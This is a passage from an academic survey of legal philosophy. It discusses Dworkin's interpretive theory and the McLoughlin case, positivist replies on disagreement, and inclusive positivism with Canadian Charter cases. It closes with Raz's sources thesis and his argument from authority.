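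A judge who follows this ideal will sometimes have to apply a principle she would not have chosen, because the rest of the law commits the community to it. Dworkin thus distinguished identifying the law from deciding what would be just.

Because no real judge could reconcile everything in a legal system, Dworkin imagined one, Hercules, with the superhuman ability, patience and time to do so. Hercules looks for the set of principles that best fits and justifies the whole of his community's law. He begins with the decisions closest to the case before him and works outwards to neighbouring areas. Real judges do only a small part of this reasoning, mostly by habit, but Hercules's reasoning shows what would make their answers correct.

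### Mrs McLoughlin at the hospital

Dworkin tested the theory on an English negligence case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, which the House of Lords decided in 1982. By Lord Wilberforce's account, a car carrying Mrs McLoughlin's husband and three of their children collided with a lorry in 1973 through the defendants' admitted negligence. Mrs McLoughlin was at home two miles away. About an hour later a friend told her of the accident and drove her to the hospital, where she learned that one of her daughters was dead. She saw her husband covered in mud and oil, heard her son screaming, and saw another daughter crying, with a cut face. She claimed damages for severe shock, depression and a change of personality.

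The trial judge rejected the claim because he thought the defendants could not reasonably have foreseen such an injury. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Stephenson thought the injury was foreseeable and the defendants owed the plaintiff a duty of care, but he refused compensation on policy grounds. Lord Justice Griffiths also thought the injury was foreseeable but limited the duty to people on the road nearby.

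Courts had already awarded damages to parents who suffered shock on seeing an accident to their child. A father who was within earshot of an accident and came upon his child just afterwards had also recovered damages, as had a rescuer at a serious accident who was unrelated to the victims. But no English court had compensated someone who was out of sight and earshot of a relative's injury, unless they came upon its immediate aftermath.

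In *Law's Empire*, Hercules considers six interpretations of these decisions:

- Only people who suffer physical injury have a right to compensation.
- People have a right to compensation for emotional injury suffered at the scene of an accident, but not for emotional injury suffered later.
- Courts should compensate emotional injury whenever doing so lowers the total cost of accidents or leaves the community richer.
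- People have a right to compensation for every injury that carelessness directly causes, however hard it was to foresee.
- People have a right to compensation for injuries that the careless person could reasonably have foreseen.
- People have that right except where it would impose a crushing financial burden, out of proportion to the careless person's fault.

Limiting compensation to physical injury fails on fit, because courts had already compensated parents for shock. The rule about the scene of the accident fits much better, and a lawyer who cared only about matching past English results might well choose it. Hercules rejects it because it states no principle of justice. It gives no moral reason why a mother's rights should depend on whether she was at the scene. Wilberforce similarly said that courts would be drawing "an arbitrary line" if they stopped at direct sight and sound. Hercules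 has therefore made a moral judgment before he reaches any tie between interpretations that fit.

Hercules rejects the interpretation about accident costs, although it may match the results of past cases. It is based on a policy of making the community better off, and Dworkin held that courts in such cases should enforce rights. Hercules also rejects a right to compensation for every direct consequence once he looks beyond cases about shock, because English negligence law generally limits compensation to foreseeable kinds of harm.

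That leaves the right to compensation for foreseeable injury, with or without an exception for crushing burdens. If the earlier cases fit both versions, Hercules has to decide which is better as a matter of political morality. He might think that a person who carelessly causes harm should bear all the loss he could have foreseen. Or he might think it unjust to ruin someone for a moment's inattention, particularly where insurance does not spread the loss. Mrs McLoughlin seems to win either way, since one mother's claim is not a crushing burden. The choice would matter when a single careless act distressed thousands of people.

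The House of Lords allowed her appeal, reversing the Court of Appeal (ICLR, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, 1982). But in giving their reasons, the judges disagreed about the grounds of law. Lord Scarman thought that courts should follow the principle of foreseeability and leave limits based on policy to Parliament, and Lord Edmund-Davies rejected that view.

Nine years later, some relatives of people caught in the Hillsborough stadium disaster brought similar claims in *Alcock*. The House of Lords set limits that it drew from Wilberforce's speech. According to the case report in the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation's disaster-law collection (IFRC, 2024), claimants had to prove close ties of love and affection with the victim and had to have been near the accident or its immediate aftermath in time and space. These limits are more generous than the rule about the scene of the accident, but similar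 in kind. Dworkin's Hercules could call *Alcock* a mistake, or he could say that a precedent has moral weight even when its reasoning is poor. If he says the latter, a lawyer advising a client after 1991 gets most of her answer from the social fact that the Lords decided as they did.

### Three positivist replies about disagreement

Leiter (2009), in *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement*, defends the explanation that Dworkin found incredible. On this view, when officials share no practice that settles a point, there is no fact about what the law is on that point. Judges who argue as if there were one are either trying to change the law, perhaps without admitting it to themselves, or honestly mistaken. Leiter thinks positivism can accept this, because such disputes are rare. He pictures all legal questions as a pyramid, with the highest court's cases at the tip and the far more numerous disputes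 that people bring to lawyers at the base. Most of these disputes never reach a court, because lawyers agree about the law well enough to tell clients whether they have a claim. Leiter argues that positivism explains this agreement, and he sees no reason to judge a theory of law mainly by how well it explains the cases at the tip.

The court statistics he cites are less lopsided than the picture. American federal district courts closed 254,850 cases in the year to March 2007, and parties filed 60,668 appeals, about one for every four cases closed. But an appeal may concern the facts or an ordinary legal error, so these numbers do not show how common theoretical disagreement is. Judges who agree about results may also disagree about grounds, since following the text and following the legislature's purpose usually lead to the same result. Leiter replies that nobody has evidence of this hidden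 disagreement. He cites a study of Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two judges on the same federal appeals court who wrote sharply opposed theories of interpretation but dissented from each other slightly less often than was typical on their court. This suggests that judges' theories have little effect on results, though it does not show that the two agreed about what makes a reading correct.

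Leiter also challenges Dworkin's reading of the dam case. Burger reviewed the Act's history in detail and concluded that Congress meant to stop species from dying out "whatever the cost". Powell wrote that he would have to enforce the absurd result if the text and history made clear that Congress intended it. Leiter infers that both judges took Congress's intention as decisive and disagreed only about the evidence for it. This correction is fair, but it leaves part of the disagreement unexplained. Burger would follow the text unless there was strong evidence that Congress did not want the result, while Powell would avoid the absurdity unless there was strong evidence that Congress did want it. The Act's history could not settle which presumption to apply.

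Shapiro finds the explanation from pretence weak for another reason. He grants that judges may have political motives for presenting new law as old, and that Burger may have accepted a wasteful result to stop judges from departing from statutes in future. But law professors, who have much less to hide, also publish many arguments about the correct way to read statutes and constitutions. If Leiter is right, many of them are mistaken about what they are doing, and he is willing to say so. Leiter later defended the theory of honest mistake against the philosopher Kevin Toh and others, arguing that it is compatible with a correct reading of Hart (Leiter (2016), in *Theoretical Disagreements in Law*).

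*How to Answer Dworkin's Argument from Theoretical Disagreement* offers a gentler reply, on which positivists need not accuse anyone of confusion or bad faith. It argues that officials have to agree only on fairly general grounds of law, and that it is a mistake to take what judges say too literally. American judges could agree, for example, that a statute's words and purpose both matter but disagree about which takes priority. This makes their disagreement intelligible, but the positivist still has to say whether there is a correct order of priority when officials have not agreed on one.

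Shapiro tries to supply what is missing with a proposal that he later developed into his "planning theory" of law. He agrees with Dworkin that the correct way to read a system's laws depends on the system's purposes, but he thinks these purposes are a matter of social fact. They are the aims, however wicked, that best explain why the system's designers gave it the shape it has. The designers also showed whom they trusted when they gave some officials wide powers and others narrow ones. If they trusted judges very little, judges should follow the plain meaning of statutes, since that method is hard to abuse. On this view, judges could sincerely disagree about the correct method because the designers' aims are hard to establish.

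This is the best of the positivist replies, since it allows Burger and Powell to have been arguing about the existing law without arguing about morals. Shapiro also defends it on the ground that people set up legal systems partly to settle moral disputes, and a judge who asks what would best justify the system reopens them. But he counts everyone who has reshaped the American system over two centuries as one of its designers, and he leaves open how their different aims combine. He also accepts that where the designers shared no understanding, a dispute about method has no answer. Dworkin would say that judges then have to choose among the designers' aims on moral grounds, and Shapiro can answer that judges who do so are no longer identifying the law.

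### Whether there is a right answer

Many of Dworkin's readers have wondered how a judge should weigh fit against justification. Suppose one interpretation fits nine precedents out of ten and is morally mediocre, and another fits seven and is admirable. There seems to be no common unit for comparing the two extra precedents with the gain in justice. In his earlier work, Dworkin treated fit mainly as a threshold an interpretation had to pass before justification counted. In *Law's Empire*, he said that fit still counts past that threshold, and that both tests belong to a single judgment of political morality. Consistency with past decisions matters because it is fair to people who relied on them and respects the institutions that made them.

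This gives Dworkin a common scale, but if the value of fit is itself a moral question, past legal practice will do little to constrain a judge who thinks consistency matters little. Dworkin replied that a judge's convictions about fit can still check her convictions about justice, as long as she holds them sincerely and does not adjust them to get the result she wants. Because this constraint operates within her own thinking, other people cannot easily tell whether she has observed it.

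Reasonable judges will therefore reach different results. Dworkin agreed, but held that there is usually one right answer, because in a rich modern legal system two interpretations will almost never be equally good. He needs this claim because, if neither of Hercules's last two interpretations is better, a judge who picks one for moral reasons has made law rather than identified it, and Hart would be right about that case.

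David Brink defends part of the claim in the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015). He imagines an old statute on handling toxic substances. Its drafters may have been wrong about which substances are toxic, and later judges may disagree, but what the statute covers depends on chemistry and biology. So disagreement about how a word applies doesn't show that it has no correct application. Brink adds that this undermines Hart's inference from controversy to gaps in the law but doesn't prove that gaps are rare. His example is also most convincing to readers who already think there are facts about fairness to discover, as there are about toxicity.

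Dworkin tried to shift the burden of proof. He argued that a judge who is unsure which interpretation is better should say so, because the claim that neither is better is a further moral claim that needs its own argument. Stephen Guest, writing in the same newsletter, defends the right-answer claim by appealing to David Hume's separation of facts from values. If Hume was right, the fact that judges disagree cannot by itself show that no answer is morally correct. This is a good reply to people who infer too much from disagreement, but it gives no positive reason to think that right answers are usual, and nobody has a way of counting them. Even where a right answer exists, two competent lawyers may be unable to convince each other of it, which matters a great deal to a client who wants to know her rights before she sues.

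### Law as a branch of morality

Dworkin last restated his view in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). Solum's *The Unity of Interpretation* treats the book as the third stage of Dworkin's theory, after the essay "Hard Cases" and *Law's Empire*. Dworkin now thought that he and the positivists had both been wrong to start by picturing law and morality as two separate systems and asking how far one depended on the other. He argued that this question has no neutral answer. Someone who settles it by looking at legal materials has already assumed that such materials determine what law is, and someone who uses moral argument has already assumed the opposite.

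Dworkin proposed that law and morality form a single system, in which law is a branch of political morality. He compared it to a family in which a parent has to decide whether to make a daughter keep a promise to her younger brother. What the parent did in earlier quarrels matters, because it would be unfair to hold one child to a promise after excusing the other. In time the family has something like a body of law, which depends on its history, but that history counts only for reasons of fairness. On this view, legal rights are the political rights that people may ask a court to enforce without waiting for a legislature to act.

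The question then becomes a moral one, about which rights courts ought to enforce on demand and how much past decisions contribute to those rights, rather than whether the tests of law include moral tests. Statutes and rulings still matter, just as the words of a promise affect what the person who made it owes.

On the new picture, an unjust law can still be law. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. Dworkin thought a judge could accept that the Act gave slaveholders a legal right, because there are general moral reasons for courts to enforce what a legislature enacts. In his view, she could still conclude that the injustice was so great that she should refuse to enforce it. So Dworkin kept a version of Bentham's distinction between deciding that something is law and deciding to comply with it, though he treated both as moral decisions.

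Positivists can accept much of this. Most agree that whether a statute gives a judge any real reason to act is a moral question. They deny that she has to answer it before she can say that the statute is in force or what it requires. Most people would say that a historian who reports Athenian ostracism has described Athenian law, though Dworkin could say she has described only the raw material from which Athenian legal rights came.

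## Inclusive positivism: morality as a test some legal systems adopt

In articles published in 1977, ten years after Dworkin's first attack, the American philosophers Philip Soper and David Lyons suggested that positivists could accept moral principles as law and still hold that law rests on social facts. Coleman (1982), in *Negative and Positive Positivism*, developed this suggestion into a theory. In their view, the officials whose practice fixes a country's tests of law could adopt moral tests, not only tests of origin such as enactment by Parliament.

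Positivists deny that law and morality are necessarily connected. In *Incorporationism, Conventionality, and the Practical Difference Thesis* (1998), Coleman notes that this denial can mean either that morality need not be a condition of legality or that it can never be one. He defends only the first, weaker claim. It allows some legal systems to make morality a condition of legality, just as some clubs require good character of their members even though clubs don't have to.

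Hart accepted inclusive positivism in a postscript to *The Concept of Law*, published in 1994, two years after his death. He denied ever meaning that the rule of recognition could test only a norm's origin, which Dworkin called its "pedigree", and Adams (2025), in *Criteria of Validity*, confirms that Hart's original text allowed other tests. Hart contrasted Britain, where whatever Parliament enacts is law, with the United States, where the ultimate tests of law might include "principles of justice or substantive moral values". He did not think every legal principle needed a moral test. He said the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong was law by pedigree, because courts had consistently invoked it.

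Hart called this view soft positivism, Dworkin called it soft conventionalism, and Coleman prefers incorporationism. The usual name, inclusive positivism, comes from the Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow, Hart's last doctoral student, who developed the position at length in *Inclusive Legal Positivism* (1994).

### Keeping norms out and letting norms in

Officials can use a moral test to keep norms out of the law, which makes morality a necessary condition of validity. A statute that Parliament has properly passed is then invalid if it breaches a certain moral right. Officials can also use a moral test to let norms in, so that a principle nobody has enacted or cited is law because it is morally correct. Morality is then a sufficient condition of validity.

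Most inclusive positivists accept morality as a necessary condition of legal validity, as Waluchow usually does. Coleman's theory also allows morality to be a sufficient condition. So does the Cambridge philosopher Matthew Kramer, who uses the term incorporationism only for this second possibility. Waluchow wrote in 2000 that he knew of no inclusive positivist who held such a view, and that absurdities would follow from it. But Kramer writes in *Law, Morality and Judicial Reasoning* (2024, edited by Bustamante, de Matos and Coelho) that Waluchow had defended an extreme form of it in an early article. Kramer adds that Waluchow conceded in 2022 that his conclusion might have been too broad. The American philosopher Kenneth Himma, who set out the distinction between necessary and sufficient moral conditions in a survey of the subject, has defended the general claim that moral tests of law are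 possible.

The legal philosopher Emad Atiq illustrates the extreme form with imaginary officials who share a convention of enforcing whatever rules are morally best. The general rule is law because the officials have adopted it, but a detailed rule about, say, when to enforce a promise is law because of its moral merit. Kramer thinks that such a system is logically possible but that no sizeable society could run one. People disagree too much about morality to get uniform guidance from it, and on many details morality has no single answer. For example, a driver could not work out by moral reasoning that a road is restricted if its street lamps are 200 yards apart but not if they are 210 yards apart.

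Kramer therefore defends a moderate form, in which moral principles become law only where the ordinary sources give no determinate answer. Section 7 of Austria's Civil Code of 1811 comes close to this. If neither the words and sense of the statutes nor analogous provisions settle a case, the judge must decide it by "natural principles of law". An exclusive positivist would read this as an instruction to judges to make new law. On Kramer's account, the correct moral principles would already be part of Austrian law before such a case arises.

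Kramer used to say that moral principles fill in the law in hard cases, but he now thinks they do so only when the law is indeterminate. A case is hard when experts disagree or are unsure about it. The law is indeterminate when it contains no correct answer to a case, even if every expert wrongly believes that it contains one.

The case of Elmer Palmer prompted inclusive positivism, but it does not easily fit Kramer's moderate form, the version that can most plausibly describe a working legal system. Judge Earl conceded that New York's statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the estate. If those statutes settled the matter, the maxim about wrongdoers has no role under the moderate form. To say that the maxim defeated the statutes, an inclusive positivist has to treat it as a limit on the legal effect of statutes, or find that the sources conflicted, as they might have if the maxim was already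 part of the common law.

### Jail for a driver who did not know

Canada added a Charter of Rights and Freedoms to its constitution in 1982. Section 7 protects everyone's life, liberty and personal security, which the state may take away only if it respects "the principles of fundamental justice". Under section 52(1) of the Constitution Act, a law is "of no force or effect" to the extent that it is inconsistent with the constitution.

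A British Columbia statute punished people for driving while prohibited or with a suspended licence. A convicted driver went to jail for at least a week, even if he did not know he had lost his licence. The province asked its Court of Appeal whether the provision was consistent with the Charter. The court held in 1983 that it was not, and the Supreme Court of Canada decided the appeal in 1985 in the *Motor Vehicle Reference*.

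Justice Lamer, who wrote the main opinion, first had to decide what "fundamental justice" covered. There was good evidence that the people who drafted section 7 had wanted only procedural protection, such as a fair hearing. ruleoflaw.ca's *The Case for a Constrained Approach to Section 7* (2016) points out that they replaced the phrase "due process of law" from an earlier Canadian bill of rights, and that the sections that follow deal with procedure. Lamer gave this evidence little weight and held that a law's content could breach section 7, however fair the trial. To stop judges from consulting their private opinions, he said they should look for the principles in the basic tenets of the legal system.

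He then applied this standard to the statute. Prison takes away liberty, so section 7 applied. The provision breached fundamental justice because it could send a blameless driver to jail, and the law had long treated it as wrong to punish people who were not at fault. Under section 1 of the Charter, a government can still save a law by showing that it is a reasonable limit on rights in a free and democratic society. The province argued that the rule helped to keep bad drivers off the road, but it could have done this while allowing drivers to prove that they had taken reasonable care, so the provision was of no force or effect.

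In *Charter Challenges* (1991), Waluchow argues that inclusive positivism gives a better account of such cases than exclusive positivism. The parties treated the question of whether it is just to imprison the blameless as a question about whether the provision was valid, and the judges said it was invalid because it was unjust. Waluchow also stresses that the wording of section 52(1) does not make a law's loss of force depend on a judge noticing its inconsistency with the constitution. On his reading, the provision was inconsistent with the constitution before any court ruled on it. An exclusive positivist has to say instead that the judges changed the law, using a power that the Charter told them to exercise on moral grounds.

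The case is weaker evidence for a moral test than it looks. Canadian and English judges had said for generations that serious crimes require a guilty mind, and a lawyer could have reported this without deciding whether they were right. The court later made the link to existing opinion explicit. According to the encyclopedia article *Section Seven of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms*, a principle of fundamental justice must be a legal principle, precise enough to apply, with "sufficient societal consensus" about its importance to a fair legal system. In 2004 the court refused to recognise the best interests of the child as such a principle, partly because it found no consensus that those interests must always prevail. How much a society agrees is a social fact, but courts still need moral reasoning to work out what an agreed principle implies for a particular statute and whether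 a breach is justified.

### Whether an unjust statute was ever law

Adams thinks that Waluchow has misdescribed what constitutional courts do. He starts from a puzzle raised by the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen. If an unconstitutional statute is not law, it is hard to see what a court is doing when it strikes the statute down. Before the US Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, a Texas statute forbade abortion except to save the mother's life, and it affected people's legal position. In some countries, only a special constitutional court may set statutes aside, and all other judges must apply an unconstitutional statute until that court does so. By contrast, any judge may ignore a "statute" issued by a patient in an asylum, which was Kelsen's example.

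Adams concludes that enactment in the proper form makes a statute law, and that constitutional rights can then require certain judges to cancel it. On this view, justice is never a condition for a law's existence. He does not side with exclusive positivists either, because he thinks they misunderstand how moral concepts work in law.

Canadian practice gives some support to each side. In a 2003 workers' compensation case, the Supreme Court said that a provision inconsistent with the Charter is in principle invalid from enactment, and that a court's declaration is only one remedy. Waluchow claims almost exactly this. Yet in 2013 the same court held that three prostitution offences breached section 7 and left them in force for a year so that Parliament could replace them. If the offences had never been law, the court must have created them for that year, which is an odd way to describe a delay.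 Adams can say more simply that they were law and that the court postponed their cancellation.

Even if Adams is right about when a statute stops being law, inclusive positivists can restate their claim. On Adams's own description, judges had a duty to strike down the British Columbia provision because it was contrary to the constitution, and the constitution refers to justice. If so, what Canadian law requires of judges still depends partly on what is just. Justice then helps determine what a valid norm requires rather than which norms are valid, but identifying the law involves both questions.

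### Agreeing on a test and disagreeing about its results

Dworkin doubted that a rule of recognition could include moral tests. On Hart's account, the rule exists only because officials converge on it. But officials disagree about what justice requires, and their rulings reflect that disagreement. Zhou (2026), in *Conventions, Disagreements, and (Hart's) Inclusive Legal Positivism*, restates the objection in a form that is harder to avoid. Pointing out that some countries have a convention of testing laws morally does not answer Dworkin, because he was asking how such a convention could exist when the test itself destroys the agreement that a convention depends on.

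Coleman answered by distinguishing the content of the rule from its application. Officials may all accept that a law is invalid if it is contrary to fundamental justice, yet disagree about whether a given law is contrary to it. Football referees accept that the whole ball must cross the line for a goal, and they still share that rule when they disagree about a particular shot. Waluchow (2021) accepts Coleman's argument in *The Origins of Inclusive Legal Positivism*.

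The exclusive positivist Andrei Marmor thinks that conventions do not have this gap between content and application. English speakers have a convention of calling nine o'clock "morning". At half past eleven some say "morning" and others say "noon", and it is pointless to ask which is correct under the convention, because the convention is only what speakers do. If moral tests for law work the same way, then when officials disagree about what justice requires, their shared rule does not settle the question and cannot have made either answer law.

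Zhou replies that Marmor takes inclusive positivism to hold that a moral reason is sufficient to make something part of a convention, when it need only hold that moral acceptability is necessary. This reply is inadequate because Marmor's point applies to both kinds of test. If the officials' rule doesn't cover a disputed statute, it can neither admit nor exclude it.

A better reply is that conventions differ in what they refer to. Suppose a village always holds its fair on the longest day of the year, and the villagers disagree about whether that is the 20th or the 21st of June this year. The question has an answer because they have agreed to follow the sun, and the sun's movement determines the date. By contrast, only usage settles when morning ends. So Coleman's distinction works for a moral test if and only if there are moral facts that settle what justice requires in the disputed cases,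 independently of what officials think. Disagreement among officials does not show whether such facts exist.

The *Motor Vehicle Reference* also illustrates a limit of the distinction. The judges were applying an accepted test when they asked whether jailing a blameless driver is unjust, but they were asking what the test was when they considered whether "fundamental justice" covers anything besides procedure. Coleman could reply that officials share only the rule that the Charter is supreme law, and that both questions are about how to apply it. This would preserve the convention but leave it with very little content. The moral test would also then belong to the Charter and not to the rule of recognition, much as the ban on unfair terms belongs to a British statute.

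Coleman's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that any moral disagreement destroys the officials' convention. It doesn't show that the disputed cases have an answer, and it works only if officials agree in enough other cases to have a shared practice. Hart thought that where officials generally disregard a system's rules, it becomes pointless to speak of what those rules require. If Canadian judges used "fundamental justice" for wholly different standards, they would have no shared test.

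### Whether every official could be wrong

If the moral test is objective, all the officials of a legal system might be mistaken about their own law. Canada's ban on assisted suicide illustrates this possibility. Sue Rodriguez, who was dying of a paralysing disease, argued that the ban breached section 7, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim by five votes to four in 1993. In *Carter v. Canada* in 2015, the court unanimously held that the ban did breach section 7, because it prevented people who were not vulnerable from getting a doctor's help to die. The court pointed to developments in the law since 1993 and new evidence about safeguards.

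If the 2015 court was right about justice and the relevant moral facts had not changed, an inclusive positivist who takes the test to be objective must say that the ban had been invalid as it applied to such people ever since the Charter took effect, and that police, prosecutors and courts had treated as law something that was not. If the test is instead what Canadians agree is fundamental, both decisions could have been right, because opinion may have changed in 22 years. But the test then depends on a social fact, so exclusive positivists can accept it. They can also accept a test that refers to the judge's own moral opinion, because they would regard it as a grant of discretion.

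In *Inclusive Legal Positivism and the Fallibility of Officials* (2024), Ehrenberg argues that this choice is fatal to the position. He grants that officials can make some mistakes about legal status. For example, a molecule-by-molecule copy of a banknote would still be counterfeit, though the highest official in the country might wrongly accept it. But he thinks officials cannot all be mistaken about what is sufficient to make something law. Law is an institution, and in an institution a condition is sufficient because the relevant people accept it as sufficient.

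Waluchow describes moral tests as only necessary conditions for legal validity, and officials can be wrong about such conditions without the system collapsing. For example, everyone might believe that a law needs the Queen's signature when she has signed nothing for years. Ehrenberg points out that officials treat a court's ruling as binding until a higher court overturns it, so the ruling is sufficient for validity even if the judge got the morality wrong. If a mistaken ruling can override a requirement, the requirement is not really necessary. He therefore concludes that the moral test guides judges without determining what is law.

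This argument would also show that a vote in Parliament merely guides the courts and does not determine what is law. A court could misread the record and rule that a bill had passed when it had failed by one vote. Officials would treat that ruling as binding too, and Ehrenberg accepts that official findings of fact can override the truth in this way. No exclusive positivist wants to say that votes do not determine law, since votes are the kind of social source on which their theory relies.

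Hart answered this in *The Concept of Law* with the example of a scorer in a game. The scorer's decisions may be final, but he is still trying to apply the scoring rule, and he can apply it wrongly. If he could not be wrong, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". The players can tolerate occasional mistakes, but if the scorer regularly ignored the rule, they would either stop accepting his decisions or be playing a different game. In the same way, inclusive positivists can accept that a system's officials are wrong about some of its moral limits, but not about most of its law.

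Himma thinks finality still matters in describing actual legal systems. In *Final Authority to Bind with Moral Mistakes*, he considers courts whose decisions bind other officials even when those decisions are morally mistaken. If every official must follow the Supreme Court of Canada's view of justice, right or wrong, the test they apply might be better described as what the court says about justice. A system with an objective moral test could be possible even if Canada does not have one. One objection is that the court's own judges ask what fundamental justice requires, not what the court will say, and in *Carter* they departed from their predecessors' answer.

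Waluchow tries to avoid choosing between objective morality and opinion. He thinks that judges have no special access to moral truth and should not impose their own views, so they should apply the community's "constitutional morality", meaning the moral commitments that its members hold deeply, that their constitutional law reflects, and that would survive an effort to make their beliefs consistent. Many people in British Columbia might have supported automatic jail for people who drove while suspended, but they probably also believed that nobody should go to prison for something that was not his fault. A judge who points out this conflict is holding them to their own convictions.

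Everyone in the community could be wrong about what their commitments imply, so an opinion poll could not settle the answer. But people can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. They might give up automatic jail, or they might decide that the ban on punishing the blameless has an exception for dangerous roads. If the right answer is the one they would actually choose after reflection, it is a complicated psychological fact. If it is the one they ought to choose, the judge must still make a moral judgment. And if their deepest commitments were cruel, a cruel law might pass the test. Waluchow's version is a plausible account of how judges should decide cases in a democracy, but it escapes the objection about collective error mainly by becoming close to a test of social fact.

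Inclusive positivism is coherent in Coleman's version, which requires only the officials' basic practice to be a social fact. Someone who thinks positivism requires every legal status to consist of social facts will say this abandons positivism, but that is a disagreement about what positivism is. Hart acknowledged a more serious difficulty in the Postscript. He declined to say whether moral judgments have objective standing, and he thought that if they do not, a law that refers to morality can only direct courts to make new law according to their best moral judgment. Inclusive positivism would then have no examples in the cases that matter. A person could therefore know everything about the practice of Canada's judges and still not know whether moral standards belong to Canadian law, because that would depend on whether moral judgments have objective standing.

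Before the Court of Appeal ruled in 1983, a lawyer advising a suspended driver would have had no decision on the provision to look up. Whichever philosophical view is right, she would have had to consider whether it was unjust to jail someone who did not know that he was breaking the law.

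## Exclusive positivism: law identified by its sources alone

Exclusive positivists agree that the suspended driver's lawyer had to think about justice, but deny that this was part of identifying the law. In their view, she had identified the law once she had read the statute, the Charter and the earlier cases on punishing people who were not at fault. After that, she was considering how a court ought to use its power to change the law, or guessing how it would.

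Joseph Raz gave this view its best-known form. In his article "Authority, Law, and Morality" (1985), he calls a law source-based if people can identify its existence and content from social facts alone, without any evaluative argument. His sources thesis holds that all law is source-based. Raz sets it out at the start of the article alongside two rivals, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *Raz and Argument from Authority Part One* (2013) explains. The incorporation thesis also counts as law whatever the source-based law entails. Under this thesis, if a statute bans unfair terms and a gym's term is in fact unfair, the law already bans that term. The coherence thesis, which is close to Dworkin's view, counts as law both the source-based law and its morally soundest justification.

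A source in Raz's sense can consist of many documents. The source of a rule in an old statute includes the decisions that interpret it, and a reader may need considerable skill to work out what they jointly require. The thesis excludes only evaluative reasoning, in which the reader decides what the law is by asking what would be good or right. It is compatible with lawmakers having moral motives. A historian can report, without agreeing, that Parliament banned a punishment because its members thought it cruel.

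### An arbitrator and a fence

Raz defended the sources thesis with an argument about authority, which he introduced with the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. Suppose they are farmers, like the pair in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Joseph Raz* (2013), and disagree about who should pay £6,000 to replace the fence between their fields. One keeps cattle, which lean on the fence, and the other grows wheat, which the fence protects. They agree to abide by the decision of a retired neighbour, who hears them both and rules that the cattle farmer must pay £4,000 and the wheat farmer £2,000.

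Her ruling gives each farmer a reason to pay that he did not have before. She should base it on reasons that already applied to them, such as whose animals do the damage and who gains from the fence. Raz calls these dependent reasons. Once she has ruled, the farmers should stop acting on their own view of those reasons and follow her ruling. If the wheat farmer weighed her ruling against the benefit to his crop, he would count that benefit twice, since she has already taken it into account. He would also restart the argument they went to her to end. Raz allows the farmers to ignore the ruling if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence turns up.

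From this example Raz drew three theses about authority in general. The dependence thesis holds that authorities should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. These need not be reasons of self-interest. For example, an officer may order soldiers into danger because they have reason to defend their country. The pre-emption thesis holds that a directive replaces some of a person's other reasons for acting, rather than being weighed alongside them. On Himma's (2007) account in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to*, authoritative directives purport to replace the subject's own judgment about what she should do.

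According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person really has authority over another is to show that the second will probably act better on the reasons that apply to him if he follows the first person's directives than if he decides for himself. Authority therefore varies with the person and the topic. A government agency may have authority over most people about which drugs are safe, but none over a pharmacologist who knows more than it does.

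As the title of Himma's article suggests, critics doubt that superior judgment is enough to give anyone a right to issue orders. A friend who is an excellent judge of character has no right to choose whom someone else marries. Raz returned to such criticisms in *The Problem of Authority* and added the condition that acting for the right reasons must matter more, on the question at hand, than deciding for oneself. This condition seems to answer the marriage example. In any case, the argument for the sources thesis relies less on who has authority than on how authority works.

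### From authority to the sources thesis

Raz's argument from authority has four premises:

1. The officials of every legal system claim that its law has legitimate authority.
2. This claim would make no sense unless law were the kind of thing that can have authority.
3. A directive can have authority only if people can find out that it exists and what it requires without relying on the reasons it should replace.
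4. Moral reasons about how people should behave are among the reasons that law should replace.

It follows that people must be able to identify the law without moral argument.

In Raz's words, the first premise is that law claims authority. It does so through its officials, who tell people that they have duties and owe obedience, whereas a robber only threatens them. The claim may well be false, and Raz thought that states generally have less authority than they claim. The second premise requires only that law could have authority. An incompetent parliament lacks authority but could gain it by governing better, whereas a volcano never could because it cannot issue directives.

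The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Raz asks what would happen if the parties learned only that the arbitrator had chosen the one fair outcome. The farmers would then have an accurate description of her ruling but still not know who owes what. To find out, they would have to settle what is fair, and if they could do that, they would not have needed her. On this argument, a law that required whatever is fair would be of just as little use to people who disagree about fairness.

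Raz adds that a directive must be, or at least be presented as, somebody's view of how its subjects should behave. Leiter took up a student's question about this condition in *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View about* (Leiter Reports, 2010). The condition matters most against Dworkin, because the principles that best justify a country's past decisions may include some that no legislator or judge ever held, and Hercules might be the first to think of them. Raz thinks the law cannot contain such principles, just as an arbitrator's ruling cannot contain a decision that the arbitrator never made.

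### Whether officials must claim authority

Himma rejects the first premise. In a 2001 essay on law's claim to legitimate authority, he argued that a society could have law even if its officials made no such claim. Dworkin attacked the same premise in "Thirty Years On", his 2002 review of a book by Coleman, using the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes as a counterexample. Holmes thought that a law attaches unwelcome consequences to certain acts, but did not think that it creates a moral duty. Dworkin argued that the United States would still have had law if most of its officials had agreed with Holmes.

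Raz can reply that a judge who privately thinks like Holmes still tells defendants that they have broken their obligations, and that law's claim to authority lies in what officials say publicly. This reply works better against the case of Holmes than against Himma's. If every official openly announced that people should comply only to avoid punishment, Raz would have to say that the country had no law, which many people would find odd if it had statutes, courts and appeals. But Raz could rely instead on the fact that even officials who claim no authority usually want people to be able to use the rules without first settling what would be right. If that is part of what makes law useful, something like the third premise survives, although it then describes good law rather than all law.

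### Which reasons a directive replaces

Dworkin also thought that Raz's idea of authority was too strict. He argued that people can treat a constitution as authoritative while using their moral convictions to decide what it requires. For example, parents might tell their son to be home at a reasonable hour. He accepts their authority and still has to judge for himself what is reasonable. If he comes home at four in the morning, his parents will say that he disobeyed them, and he can hardly answer that they gave him no instruction about it.

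Raz can say that the parents settled one matter, that their son may not stay out as late as he likes, and left another to his judgment. This reply is sensible, but it weakens his argument. The arbitrator who says only "do what is fair" doesn't help the farmers, because fairness was all they disagreed about. The parents' instruction helps somewhat, even though following it takes judgment. So the arbitrator example shows that a directive is useless if it hands back the whole dispute, but not that a directive contains only what people can find in it without judgment.

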